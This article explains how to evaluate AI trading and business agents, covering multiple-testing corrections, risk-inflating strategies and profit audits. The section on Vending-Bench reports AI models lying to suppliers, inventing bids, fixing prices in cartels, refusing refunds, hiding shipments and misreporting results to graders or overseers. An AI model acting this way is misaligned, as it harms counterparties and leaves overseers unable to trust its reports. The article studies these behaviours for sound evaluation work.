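The other three failed. Zhang had expected fewer than 10% of papers to report how many strategies they had tried, and fewer than 5% to adjust for it. Instead, 40% gave a count or an adjusted result, and 9% adjusted. But 13 of the 23 papers that gave only a count reported the number of repeated runs of one configuration with different seeds, which doesn't show how many other configurations the researchers discarded. Without those 13, the share of papers giving a count or an adjusted result falls to 23%, still well above the prediction.

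Zhang also expected higher Sharpe ratios in papers with short tests and in papers that ignored costs. Only 13 papers stated a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion, far too few to tell whether either pattern exists. The correlation between the ratio and test length was −0.10 (p = 0.36). The median ratio was 3.46 in the two papers that ignored costs and 1.62 in those that included them.

The median of all 13 ratios was 2.0. With a year of data, the best of 25 strategies without skill would reach about the same ratio. Twenty-five attempts is a modest number for a research project, and most papers give the reader no way to rule out that many attempts. This doesn't show that the strategies were worthless.

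Language models coded papers from a collection assembled by Zhang, who sells research tools in this area. A program checked that every quotation supporting a code was genuine, and a second coding of 18 papers agreed with the first on trial counts in 89% of cases. The shares are probably accurate to within several percentage points for this collection, but are less certain for the field.

### Counting trials that resemble each other

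The formula for the expected best assumes independent trials, but a search rarely produces them. The course slides *Week 10* describe a search through 200 trading signals, each tested with five cost assumptions and three trading schedules, and count this as 3,000 trials. For a year of data, the expected best of 3,000 trials is 3.6. But changing the assumed costs barely alters a strategy's returns, so these trials are not independent. With 200 trials, the expected best would be 2.8.

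If all the trials are correlated to the same degree, for instance because they all hold technology shares, the variance of their Sharpe ratios, V, is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, √V falls from 1 to 0.71, and the expected best Sharpe ratio of 100 trials falls from 2.5 to 1.8. The measured V already reflects this correlation, so the tester should leave N, the number of trials, at 100.

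If the 100 trials are instead 20 different strategies in five almost identical versions each, V is as large as for 20 independent trials, so the tester has to set N to 20, which gives 1.9. To find the near-copies, the tester can calculate the correlation between every pair of return series, group those correlated above about 0.9, and count the groups. The cutoff is arbitrary, so it is worth trying a few.

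How strategies are counted can decide whether the best one passes. GPT-4.1's 99 strategies used only 22 different combinations of signals. Gencay counted all 99, which is the cautious choice, and the best one scored 0.86. With N = 22 and the same V, it would score about 0.96, just above the pass mark. But strategies with the same signals can have different settings, so 22 isn't clearly the right number. Results from the later years settled the question better than any count could.

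If the tester has the returns of every trial, they can use the bootstrap for leaderboards without making this choice, because the returns of copies rise and fall together in the simulation as they did in the search.

### Rules for an honest count

Most of these corrections depend on facts that nobody can recover after the test, so the organizer has to collect them from the start.

1. Register every entry before it begins. The registration should name the model version, the prompt, the number of runs, the dates, the score and the pass mark. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, show how strict this can be. They froze their plan with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and software kept the test prices locked until they had done so. They then opened the prices once. Their own model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.065 with daily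 price moves in the last quarter before the test and 0.020 in the test. Some trading rules that had reached Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the earlier data failed.
2. Score every start. The organizer should give each run a number when it begins, so that a missing number reveals a missing run, and should publish the reason for every void run.
3. Keep dead agents on the board. A bankrupt agent stays at zero until the season ends and counts in every average of final balances. If an owner withdraws an agent that still has money, the board should show the date and the balance, and treat the money as cash from then on. Otherwise owners can improve the average by withdrawing whatever is losing.
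4. Log all trials automatically, with their returns, and print the number next to the winner's score. The log has to include the versions that the owner tested in private. An organizer can't inspect those, but can ask for a signed count and refuse to rank entries that come without one.

If nobody logged the attempts, no formula can correct the old result. The owner can still register the winning agent unchanged and test it on new data, where it counts as a single trial and needs no deflation.

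## Correcting for risk-taking that inflates returns

Even a complete record of runs and trials doesn't show how much risk an agent took. Making larger fair bets raises an agent's chance of finishing first or reaching a high profit target without raising its expected profit. An agent can also choose bets that nearly always pay a little and very rarely lose everything, so its record looks steady until the loss happens.

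### The most that luck can do

An agent without skill can pass Suleyman's test, which asks an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million, about one time in ten. Suppose many agents start with $100,000, make only fair bets and can't lose more than they have. Fair bets leave their average balance at $100,000. If more than a tenth reached $1 million, the average would exceed $100,000, because no agent can have a negative balance to offset their gains. In general, the chance of multiplying one's money by G with fair bets is at most 1/G.

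An agent reaches this limit if it keeps betting until it has either the target or nothing. At even odds, it could stake everything on each of its first three bets. If it wins all three, it has $800,000 and stakes only the $200,000 it still needs. If it loses that bet, it stakes $400,000 of its remaining $600,000, and so on.

Slightly unfair odds hardly change the result, as long as the bets are large. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that this bold style of play gives a gambler the best chance of reaching a goal when the odds are unfavorable, as *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* explains. An agent that plays this way, betting on red at a roulette wheel with one zero, reaches $1 million 9.0% of the time. If it bets $10,000 at a time instead, its chance falls to 0.3%, because it has to make many more bets and the casino has an advantage in each. Trading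 costs therefore offer little protection against an agent that makes a few huge bets.

The 1/G limit fails if the bets are better than fair or if the agent can lose other people's money. Bets on the share market can be better than fair because investors are paid for taking risk. If the market's Sharpe ratio is 0.4, the standard model of option prices implies that an agent with no skill could put everything into the right options on a share index and have a 14% chance of a tenfold gain over three months, or 19% over a year. If suppliers give the agent credit, so that it can lose $100,000 of their money as well as its own, its chance of a tenfold gain is up to 2 in 11, or 18%. The tester should either forbid credit or use the higher figure.

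### How many successes are enough

If each agent without skill has a 10% chance of becoming a millionaire, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so one millionaire among ten agents doesn't show skill. The table uses the same 10% chance per attempt and gives the number of successes that an agent without skill would reach less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts | Successes needed | Passes without skill | Passes if the agent succeeds 30% of the time | Passes if it succeeds 50% of the time |
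|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 35% | 83% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 76% | 99% |

A single attempt can't pass at the 5% level. Five attempts are no better than three here, because luck would produce at least two successes in five 8% of the time, so the tester has to require three. The rules for five and ten attempts still meet the 5% level if the chance of a lucky success is 14%.

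The rules depend on the multiple, not the amount, so a tester with a small budget can ask agents to turn $1,000 into $10,000. A lower multiple makes each success weaker evidence. If the target is to double the money, an agent has to succeed in five out of five attempts or nine out of ten.

The attempts must also be independent. Ten agents that all buy the same cryptocurrency on the same day pass or fail together, and about one time in ten they all pass.

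A tester can use the size of the gain as well as the number of successes. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) subtracts the market's contribution from each return, compounds what is left, and turns the 1/G limit into a significance test. To pass at the 5% level, the adjusted balance has to grow twentyfold, or 2,000-fold if the agent was picked as the best of 100. Truth Terminal's wallet grew about twentyfold, which would be just enough if nobody had tried any other agents.

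The growth test is strict even for Warren Buffett. His company, Berkshire Hathaway, has a t-statistic of 3.92 in an ordinary regression (p = 0.00005), but its p-value under the growth test is 0.013. Foster and colleagues make the test more sensitive by calculating what an investor would have earned by borrowing to buy more of the shares, with insurance against ruin each month, which lowers the p-value to 0.00095. But if Berkshire was the best of 500 companies, the corrected p-value is 0.475.

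Fixing the end date in advance also matters because an agent can disguise market exposure as alpha. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that had double exposure to the American market from 1926 to mid-1968, then bet against it at the same strength until 2010. Its average exposure over the whole period was zero, so the regression subtracts nothing. By mid-1968 the fund had grown 226-fold, and a test on its highest balance would have indicated skill with a p-value of 0.0044.

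### Why a ranking favors volatile agents

Suppose ten agents without skill compete for a year. Nine have a volatility of 10% and the tenth has a volatility of 60%. If their returns follow a bell curve around zero, the volatile agent finishes first about 40% of the time, with an average return of nearly 60% when it does. It also finishes last about 40% of the time, but readers of a leaderboard pay less attention to that end. The volatile agent would still win about one season in three if it lost 10% a year on average. (With returns that compound through the year, the 40% becomes about 30%, since large losses take longer to recover from.)

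Agents that can see the ranking have a reason to change their risk during the season. An agent that is 10 points behind the leader with three months left has a 2% chance of catching up if the difference between their returns over those months has a standard deviation of 5 points. If it takes enough risk to raise the standard deviation to 30 points, its chance is 37%.

Fund managers face the same incentive, because new money flows mainly to the year's top funds (*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, 2024). *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds behind at mid-year tended to raise their volatility more in the remaining months than funds that were ahead.

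Later evidence is mixed. *Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Melton, Zorn and DeFusco) found no such behavior among global and international funds. *Fund performance and subsequent risk* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) points out that shares tend to become more volatile after they fall, so a losing fund's volatility can rise even if its manager does nothing. It uses funds' holdings to separate that effect from changes the managers made. A tester who suspects an agent of gambling to catch up should likewise compare what it held before and after it fell behind. Not showing agents the standings removes much of the problem.

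### Small gains and a hidden disaster

An agent can also use fair bets to produce a record that looks almost free of risk. Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* how to fake a gain of 10% a year above the return on a safe investment. Suppose an agent has $100,000 and sells 110,000 options, each of which pays the buyer $1 if a share index falls below a certain level. If the chance of such a fall is 1 in 11, a fair price is about 9.1 cents, so the agent collects $10,000 and now has $110,000, exactly enough to pay every buyer. The agent has a 10 in 11 chance of keeping all of this money, but loses it all if the index falls below the level.

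The agent's expected gain is zero, but its chance of five good years in a row is (1/1.1)⁵, or 62%, and its chance of ten is 39%. The 1/G limit gives the same figures, since five years at 10% multiply the money by 1.61 and 1/1.61 is 0.62.

An agent can do this without options. Suppose it has $10,230, bets $10 on a coin toss, doubles its stake after every loss and starts again at $10 after a win. Each round earns $10 unless the agent loses ten times in a row, which happens in one round in 1,024 on average and takes all or nearly all of its money. After 100 rounds, it has a 91% chance of being ahead by $1,000. A business agent can take a similar risk by selling long guarantees cheaply, because the sales count during the test and the claims arrive later.

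In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) tested this kind of strategy on real market prices from 1992 to 1999. His imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, started with $10 million and regularly sold put options on the S&P 500, which pay the buyer if the index falls below a set level. That level was usually about 7% below the index at the time of sale.

| | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
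| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The fund's t-statistic is 1.94 × √8 = 5.5, though its strategy involved no forecasting. The fund lost money in August and September 1998 but gained 87% over the full year. No crash large enough to ruin it occurred in those eight years.

Even a long record is not enough to estimate how likely such a crash is. Lo calculates that it takes 475 years of data to estimate a yearly probability of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point. An agent's owner may not know about the danger either. Foster and Young note that it makes little difference to investors whether a manager is deceiving them or sincerely believes in a lucky strategy. It likewise makes little difference to someone reading a leaderboard whether the owner knows.

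### Copying a skilled manager's record

Foster and Young prove more generally that someone without skill has a chance of exactly reproducing any series of yearly gains above a benchmark, even a brilliant manager's, without knowing how the manager earned it. The probability is at least one divided by the series' total growth. The imitator invests in the benchmark and sells options of the right price once in each period. The probability can be higher because sellers of such options usually receive a little more than a fair price.

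This undermines most attempts to pay only for skill. In one example, a fund starts with $100 million, and the manager receives 2% of the fund and 20% of any excess return each year. A manager who truly beats a safe investment by 10% a year earns over $80 million in fees over ten years. An imitator can expect more than $40 million, even after allowing for the chance of ruin.

Foster and Young examine four proposed remedies:

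- Paying the bonus only when the fund reaches a new high has no effect, because the imitator's fund rises every year until it collapses.
- Delaying the bonus for ten years still leaves the imitator with an expected bonus of about $43 million, since the growth of the fund offsets the risk of collapse.
- Making managers invest their own money doesn't change the ratio of an imitator's expected wealth to a skilled manager's.
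- A penalty for losses requires a deposit. A deposit large enough to deter imitators also deters skilled managers, who could earn more by investing the money themselves.

*Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their returns. A leaderboard is an especially weak scheme because the winner gets publicity and the losers lose little. The result assumes that managers care mostly about expected earnings. A cautious manager might not fake returns of 10% a year, since doing so carries a 38% risk of ruin within five years. But a manager can spread that risk by opening several funds under different names, and the owner of an AI agent can do the same by opening a few more accounts. If ten accounts each fake 10% a year with separate bets, about six will have clean records after five years.

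### Sharpe ratios and how to inflate them

Ranking agents by Sharpe ratio instead of return largely removes the advantage of being volatile. Doubling every bet doubles both the excess return and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same. In the season with nine calm agents and one volatile one, each agent would have about a 10% chance of finishing first if ranked this way.

The Sharpe ratio does not correct for the hidden risk of disaster, and can make taking that risk more attractive. An agent that fakes exactly the same gain every month has zero volatility, and therefore an infinite Sharpe ratio, until it collapses. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* describes rare, large losses as especially well suited to disguising luck as skill.

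*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes two other ways to inflate the Sharpe ratio. A fund that owns assets without a clear market price can report a gain of 6% and a loss of 2% as two gains of 2%, which leaves the average unchanged and removes the volatility. A manager can also stop taking risks after early luck. For example, an agent could bet 5% of its money on a coin flip in January and, if it wins, keep everything in government bills until December. A win of any size would then give it a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.0. The agent has a 50% chance of this result, whereas an unskilled agent that trades steadily all year reaches 1.0 only about 16% of the time.

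The Sharpe ratio also doesn't stop agents from changing their risk late in a season. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* finds that managers who maximize the ratio adjust their risk later in the period, and that their focus on a short period costs long-term investors money.

### A measure that is harder to manipulate

In 2007 the economists William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch designed a score that an uninformed manager can't expect to raise by such tricks. Rácz gives the formula:

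score = 1 / ((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln( average of [(1 + return) / (1 + risk-free rate)]^(1 − ρ) )

Δt is the length of each period in years, and ρ, usually between 2 and 4, sets how heavily the score penalizes risk. The score is the yearly return above the risk-free rate that, if earned with certainty, would be as good as the agent's actual record.

Suppose a steady agent earns 8%, 2%, 6% and 4% over four years, a wild one earns 80%, −30%, 60% and −30%, and the risk-free rate is zero. With ρ = 3, the formula raises each year's growth factor (1.8 for an 80% gain) to the power −2. For the wild agent, this gives 0.31, 2.04, 0.39 and 2.04, which average 1.195. The natural logarithm of 1.195 is 0.178, and dividing by −2 gives −8.9%.

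| | Steady agent | Wild agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain over four years | 21% | 41% |
| Score with ρ = 2 | 4.8% | −0.9% |
| Score with ρ = 3 | 4.8% | −8.9% |
| Score with ρ = 4 | 4.8% | −14.9% |

The wild agent made twice as much money but scored worse than government bills at every setting of ρ. The gap depends heavily on ρ, so the tester has to choose ρ before the test.

An agent also can't game the score by stopping after an early win, because each period enters the average separately and early luck doesn't change the value of later decisions. With ρ = 3 and monthly returns, an agent that stakes 5% on a coin flip in January and then holds Treasury bills scores 4.7% if it wins and −5.4% if it loses, so on average it would score higher by not betting.

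The measure is "manipulation-proof" only as an average over everything that might have happened, and a published record contains only what did happen. An agent that fakes 10% a year and gets through five years without the disaster, as 62% of such agents do, scores 9.5% at any setting. If the disaster occurs, the score is minus infinity. Lo's fund also does very well. Rácz gives an approximation that needs only the average and volatility of returns, and with ρ = 3 it puts the fund's score at roughly 35% a year, against 11% for the index.

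Rácz also describes a warning sign called the doubt ratio, which is approximately one plus twice the average excess return divided by the variance. It is very high when returns are suspiciously smooth. In a study of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a doubt ratio significantly above 150, and other tests for manipulation also flagged about 80% of these. The ratio would catch an agent that reports exactly the same gain every month. But a fund that sells disaster insurance can easily pass, since the ratio for Lo's fund is about 20, hardly more than the index's 17 or so.

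### Log growth and the size of bets

A simpler score is average log growth, the natural logarithm of the final balance divided by the starting balance, averaged over runs. KellyBench scores each matchday by the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. Its name comes from John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out how much to stake on a favorable bet to make money grow fastest in the long run. Grady and colleagues give the rule for a bet that either wins or loses:

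share of money to stake = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the probability of winning and r is the profit on each £1 staked if the bet wins. At even odds, a bettor who wins 55% of the time should stake 10% of their bankroll. If the bookmaker returns only £1.90 for each £1 staked on a winning bet, r is 0.9 and the share falls to 5%.

Betting more than this raises the average profit and ruins most bettors. The table shows what happens to £1,000 after 100 bets at even odds with a 55% chance of winning each:

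| Share staked each time | Average final balance | Typical (median) final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1,647 | £1,455 |
| 10% | £2,705 | £1,650 |
| 20% | £7,245 | £986 |
| 40% | £50,505 | £11 |

The average in the last row comes from a few enormous winners. A tester who ranks agents by expected profit would put the last strategy first, although its typical user loses 99% of the money. Ranking the strategies by log growth gives the same order as ranking them by the last column.

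The second and third rows also show that a small misjudgment can erase an agent's profit. An agent that wins 55% of its bets but believes it wins 60% will stake 20% of its money each time and typically end up with slightly less than it started with. Grady and colleagues note that the horse-racing bettor Bill Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason. A low log score can therefore come from poor forecasts or from good forecasts with oversized bets, and the tester has to look at the bets to tell which.

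The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one run that loses everything makes the average log growth minus infinity, even if nine other runs double their money and the average balance rises 80%. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the result depend heavily on the number chosen. Counting the ruined run as 1% of its starting balance gives an average equivalent to a gain of 18% per run, while counting it as 0.1% gives a loss of 6%. It is clearer to publish the number of ruined runs next to the average log growth of the rest.

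Short of ruin, log growth penalizes risk less than the manipulation-proof score, which approaches log growth as ρ approaches 1. The wild agent in the earlier example has a log growth of 8.6% a year, compared with 4.9% for the steady one, so the two scores rank them in opposite orders. Log growth suits someone who will reinvest everything for a very long time, which few owners of an agent will do. Like the other scores, it doesn't penalize an agent for the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

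### Limits on losses and borrowing

A tester can restrict what the agents do instead of adjusting the score. A common rule stops any agent whose drawdown, the fall from its account's highest balance so far, reaches a limit such as 20%. This ends reckless runs early but also stops many agents that were only unlucky. An agent with no skill and a volatility of 20% hits the 20% limit after about a year on average. At a volatility of 60% it takes about 40 days, and at 10% about four years.

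A drawdown limit works only against losses that build up gradually. With monthly checks, it would have stopped Lo's fund at the end of September 1998, after the fund lost 32% in two months, but by then the fund had almost seven years of excellent results. An agent whose options bankrupt it in a single afternoon would be ruined before the limit took effect.

A leverage cap limits an agent's positions to some multiple of its own money. It prevents losses that fall on lenders, which helps keep the 1/G limit valid. It doesn't prevent an agent from losing its own money on a single bet. The agent that faked 10% a year never borrowed anything and always had enough cash to pay its buyers. An agent can also spend its entire balance on options that will probably expire worthless. The cap works better if the tester applies it to the largest loss an agent could suffer in a severe market move rather than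 to the size of its positions.

### Stress tests of open positions

To find that loss, the tester recalculates the value of the agent's open positions after an imagined disaster. Lo's fund would have failed such a test at the start. In December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 contracts that would pay out if the index fell below 360, each covering 100 units of the index. A 20% fall, like the one that happened in a single day in October 1987, would have taken the index to about 310. After subtracting the premiums it had collected, the fund would have lost $10.5 million, more than all the money it had.

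But even a complete list of positions can hide the risk, as Lo shows with a second imaginary fund. It owns ordinary shares, but its trading rule imitates the sale of put options on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25. The rule buys more shares when the price falls and sells when it rises, which looks like bargain hunting. When one share dropped from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. A tester who calculates the effect of a fall to $15 on the 5,850 shares gets a loss of about $148,000, but the fund would lose around $100 million if the price fell to $15 gradually and it kept following its rule.

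This fund is dangerous because of what it will do next. A tester can't put a human manager through a simulated crash, but can copy an AI agent, along with its notes and positions, and run the copies through one. If the agent doubles its bets as prices fall, the tester will see the copies do so. However, the copies may behave differently if the model recognizes the simulation, and the test covers only the disasters that the tester thought of.

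No score, limit or stress test can detect a disaster that hasn't happened and doesn't show in the agent's positions or its behavior in simulated crashes. The 1/G limit still accounts for that risk, but it requires a long track record. An agent that beats its benchmark by 10% every year needs more than 31 years to grow twentyfold relative to that benchmark.

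## Checking how the money was made

A profit that recurs in every run and remains after a correction for risk may still come from something other than the skill being tested. An agent may earn extra money every time by cheating its suppliers, and an agent whose owner quietly pays its bills will look profitable as long as the payments continue. The tester therefore has to check the transactions to find out what the agent did, what its developer contributed and why outsiders dealt with it.

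### Agents that deceive and collude

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells agents they will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of a simulated year. The company reads the agents' emails and reasoning after each run, so its posts are the best record so far of how agents behave when only money counts.

Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year in early 2026 with about $8,017. The business magazine Inc. quotes Andon Labs' finding that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models". According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else, and its year-end notes listed unpaid refunds among its successful strategies. In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents share a location, it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and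 that the model also steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports Andon Labs' account of how the model behaved. It invented competing bids when it bargained with suppliers. It broke 11 truces with rival agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Over six arena games it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Agents could complain to a simulated management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

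Opus 5's record of $11,182 comes from solo runs, as the Japanese site TechFeed reports. In the competitive arena it made about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly $7,400. TechRepublic attributes the record to the arena, which makes the misconduct look more profitable than anyone has shown. Broken truces can't have contributed to the record, because a solo agent has no rivals. The refunds were also small. If both refund totals cover the same six games, matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 about $108 a game, or 1.5% of its arena balance. The invented bids may have mattered more, since a lower price applies to every later order, but their effect on the balance is unknown.

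Later models have not followed a steady trend. In September 2026, Andon Labs reported on three new ones, which all deceived suppliers but did not collude:

| Model | Average balance alone | Lied to suppliers | Fixed prices with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
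| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Rejected the idea about 30 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule keeps honest mistakes out of the count, but it probably misses some lies.

The models from earlier in 2026 were just as uneven. Andon Labs found no deception in Claude Opus 4.8, though it still fixed prices. Its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, lied to suppliers again. For a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten, so the counts alone are not strong evidence that Fable 5 is more collusive.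 Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

A model can evidently score high without misconduct, since the one at the top of the table never lied. Misconduct doesn't guarantee a high score either, because Fable 5 started every cartel in its arena games and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. These comparisons don't show whether misconduct raises earnings, because the models differ in many other ways. Opus 4.8, for example, behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but mostly because it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine nearly empty. To measure how misconduct affects earnings, a tester has to run the same model twice, with the simulator enforcing a rule against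 misconduct in only one of the runs.

A developer's own honesty tests don't replace reading the logs. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. That finding and the evidence of deception in the logs may well both be correct, because a model that is honest with its user can still deceive a simulated wholesaler.

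### Flaws in the simulator

Ignoring refund requests was profitable because the simulator didn't penalize it. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A real customer can dispute the card payment or warn other customers, so profit made this way wouldn't carry over to a real business.

A simulation can also contain ordinary programming errors. Suppose a bug delivers 5% of orders twice. An agent that buys $12,000 of goods in a year would receive $600 of free stock, perhaps without noticing. The tester can catch most such errors by keeping double-entry accounts for the whole simulated world. Every dollar or can of soda that the agent gains has to leave another account, and the program reports an error if the totals don't match.

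Double-entry accounts don't reveal a missing penalty, because they still balance without it. To find one, it helps to sort an agent's actions by earnings per step and read the most profitable ones. After fixing a flaw, the tester should rerun every agent, including those that didn't seem to use it.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent exploited a flaw in the simulator or failed a deliberate test of honesty. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it was never charged for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. The agents behaved badly whether the designer planted these billing and shipping mistakes or they were bugs, but if they were bugs, the tester also has to correct every agent's score.

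The tester should rely on recorded actions, because an agent's description of its own work may be false. Because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest, peralice nearly dismissed several warnings that it was cheating as errors by the automatic grader. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported.

### What the developer adds or leaves out

A developer can train a model on the benchmark's own environment. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, about the shop in its office, suggests that training which rewards sound business decisions might produce better managers. A model that has practiced in thousands of copies of one simulated shop will be good at running that shop, and its profit will recur in every new run, but this doesn't show general business skill. To check whether a score depends on such practice, the tester can change the simulated shop,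 as in the controls for foreknowledge. If the change lowers most models' profits by about $1,000 but lowers one model's by $4,000, that model's original score probably depended on practice.

Developers have reason to care about these scores. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman used GPT-5.5's results to mock Anthropic. It also reports that Andon Labs earns most of its income by testing unreleased models for the leading AI companies, so the companies it ranks are also its customers.

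The settings matter too, particularly when someone chooses them after seeing a result. Opus 4.8 did so badly at its maximum reasoning effort that Andon Labs tried a lower one, and the model's balance improved a good deal. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) offers a plausible reason. At the maximum setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it filled its memory and had to summarize its history more than twice as often. The company rightly published both results, but if only models that disappoint are retested with different settings, the ranking favors them.

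Human help is harder to see in a final balance. By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven real vending machines run by AI agents in offices, with total sales of more than $14,000. Its *Safety Report* (2025) states that none made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. Staff reminded agents of their profit goal, and a human reviewer stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license language algorithms for a customer. The agents did not pay for this management, although in Project Vend the agent had to pay an hourly fee when Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop.

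Deducting computing costs can change the gap between two models' results. A simulated year costs $810 to run with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so deducting these costs shrinks Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Before making this deduction, the tester has to check whether the balance already includes a charge for computing. The summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists a fee of $100 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) among the agent's instructions. If the simulator collects that fee, subtracting the whole computing bill would count part of it twice.

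### Customers who know that the seller is an AI

Some people buy from an AI because it is an AI. Andon Labs' agent Mona runs a café in Stockholm, and Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news, credits it with 44,000 kronor in sales (a few thousand US dollars). Mona also hosts events about AI agents, including one run at a loss for exposure. Seeking customers who enjoy the novelty is a reasonable business decision, but AI cafés won't be able to rely on it once they are common.

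Some customers treat the agent as a game. In Project Vend, Anthropic's employees talked the agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, into giving them discount codes and free goods. It offered employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. It dropped the discount when someone questioned it, then brought it back within days. It also missed a profit through its own error, when it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

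At one of the seven machines, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It reported the sale to Andon Labs as a major cash injection. By its own estimate, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40 of revenue. Andon Labs found that people tried to trick the agents several times a day at most locations, far more often than in an ordinary shop. Profit at such locations therefore partly measures how well the agent resists tricks, and may understate what it would earn from ordinary customers.

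The tester can separate these effects by waiting until the test ends to publicize it and by recording how each customer found the shop. Sales to people who followed a link from a news story should be reported separately.

### Followers and thin markets

An audience can also create a trading profit. Suppose a contest displays each trade as it happens. An agent puts $10,000 into a small cryptocurrency at $1.00, followers copy it and push the price to $1.08, and the agent sells to them for a gain of $800. The price then falls back to $1.00. The agent's gain came from its followers' money, and its forecast was worthless. Followers can also cost an agent money by guessing what it will buy next and buying it first.

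The organizer can measure this by displaying a random half of the trades immediately and the rest only after the agent has closed the position. If the displayed trades gain 0.9% on average and the hidden ones 0.2%, the audience accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the displayed trades' gain. An organizer who only wants a score without this effect can hide all trades until the season ends.

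In a thinly traded market, an agent can inflate its reported gains even without followers, because most leaderboards value holdings at the last traded price and the agent's own purchases can raise that price. Suppose it has spent $10,000 on 100,000 tokens, and its final small purchase goes through at $0.15. The leaderboard values the tokens at $15,000, a gain of 50%. But buyers at that point want only 20,000 tokens at $0.14, 30,000 at $0.11 and 50,000 at $0.06. Selling everything would bring in $9,100, a loss of $900. Truth Terminal's million-dollar wallet may also be overvalued, since a promoter that starts selling its own coin may find few buyers at the quoted price.

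### A profit audit

An auditor needs the complete list of transactions, the agent's messages and the bills that other people paid on the agent's behalf. The audit then has five steps.

1. Trace every dollar to a counterparty. Independent customers count as income. Money from the developer, the organizer or an admirer is a subsidy. Transfers from other agents need a particularly close look, because agents in Vending-Bench Arena can send one another money, and an owner with three accounts could use two of them to enrich the third.
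2. Subtract all costs, including computing, human work at a normal wage, and goods or advertising that somebody supplied free. The cost of building the agent's software can go on a separate line, because the owner pays it only once.
3. Value holdings at what the agent could sell them for, and deduct what it still owes, such as undelivered orders, unpaid refunds or store credit.
4. Flag transactions that broke a rule. The tester must write the rules before the test and include them in the agent's instructions.
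5. Report the profit with and without the flagged gains.

Here is an invented example. An agent runs an online shop for three months, and its owner announces a profit of $2,400.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $6,000 |
| Gift from someone who read about the experiment | $500 |
| Goods and advertising | −$4,700 |
| Unsold stock, at the shop's own prices | $600 |
| Announced profit | $2,400 |
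| Remove the gift | −$500 |
| Value the stock at the $200 a wholesaler would pay | −$400 |
| Cost of delivering orders that customers have already paid for | −$350 |
| Computing | −$480 |
| 20 hours of human help at $25 | −$500 |
| Profit after all costs | $170 |
| Refunds that the agent owed and refused | −$150 |
| Discounts that it obtained with invented bids | −$240 |
| Profit without prohibited gains | −$220 |

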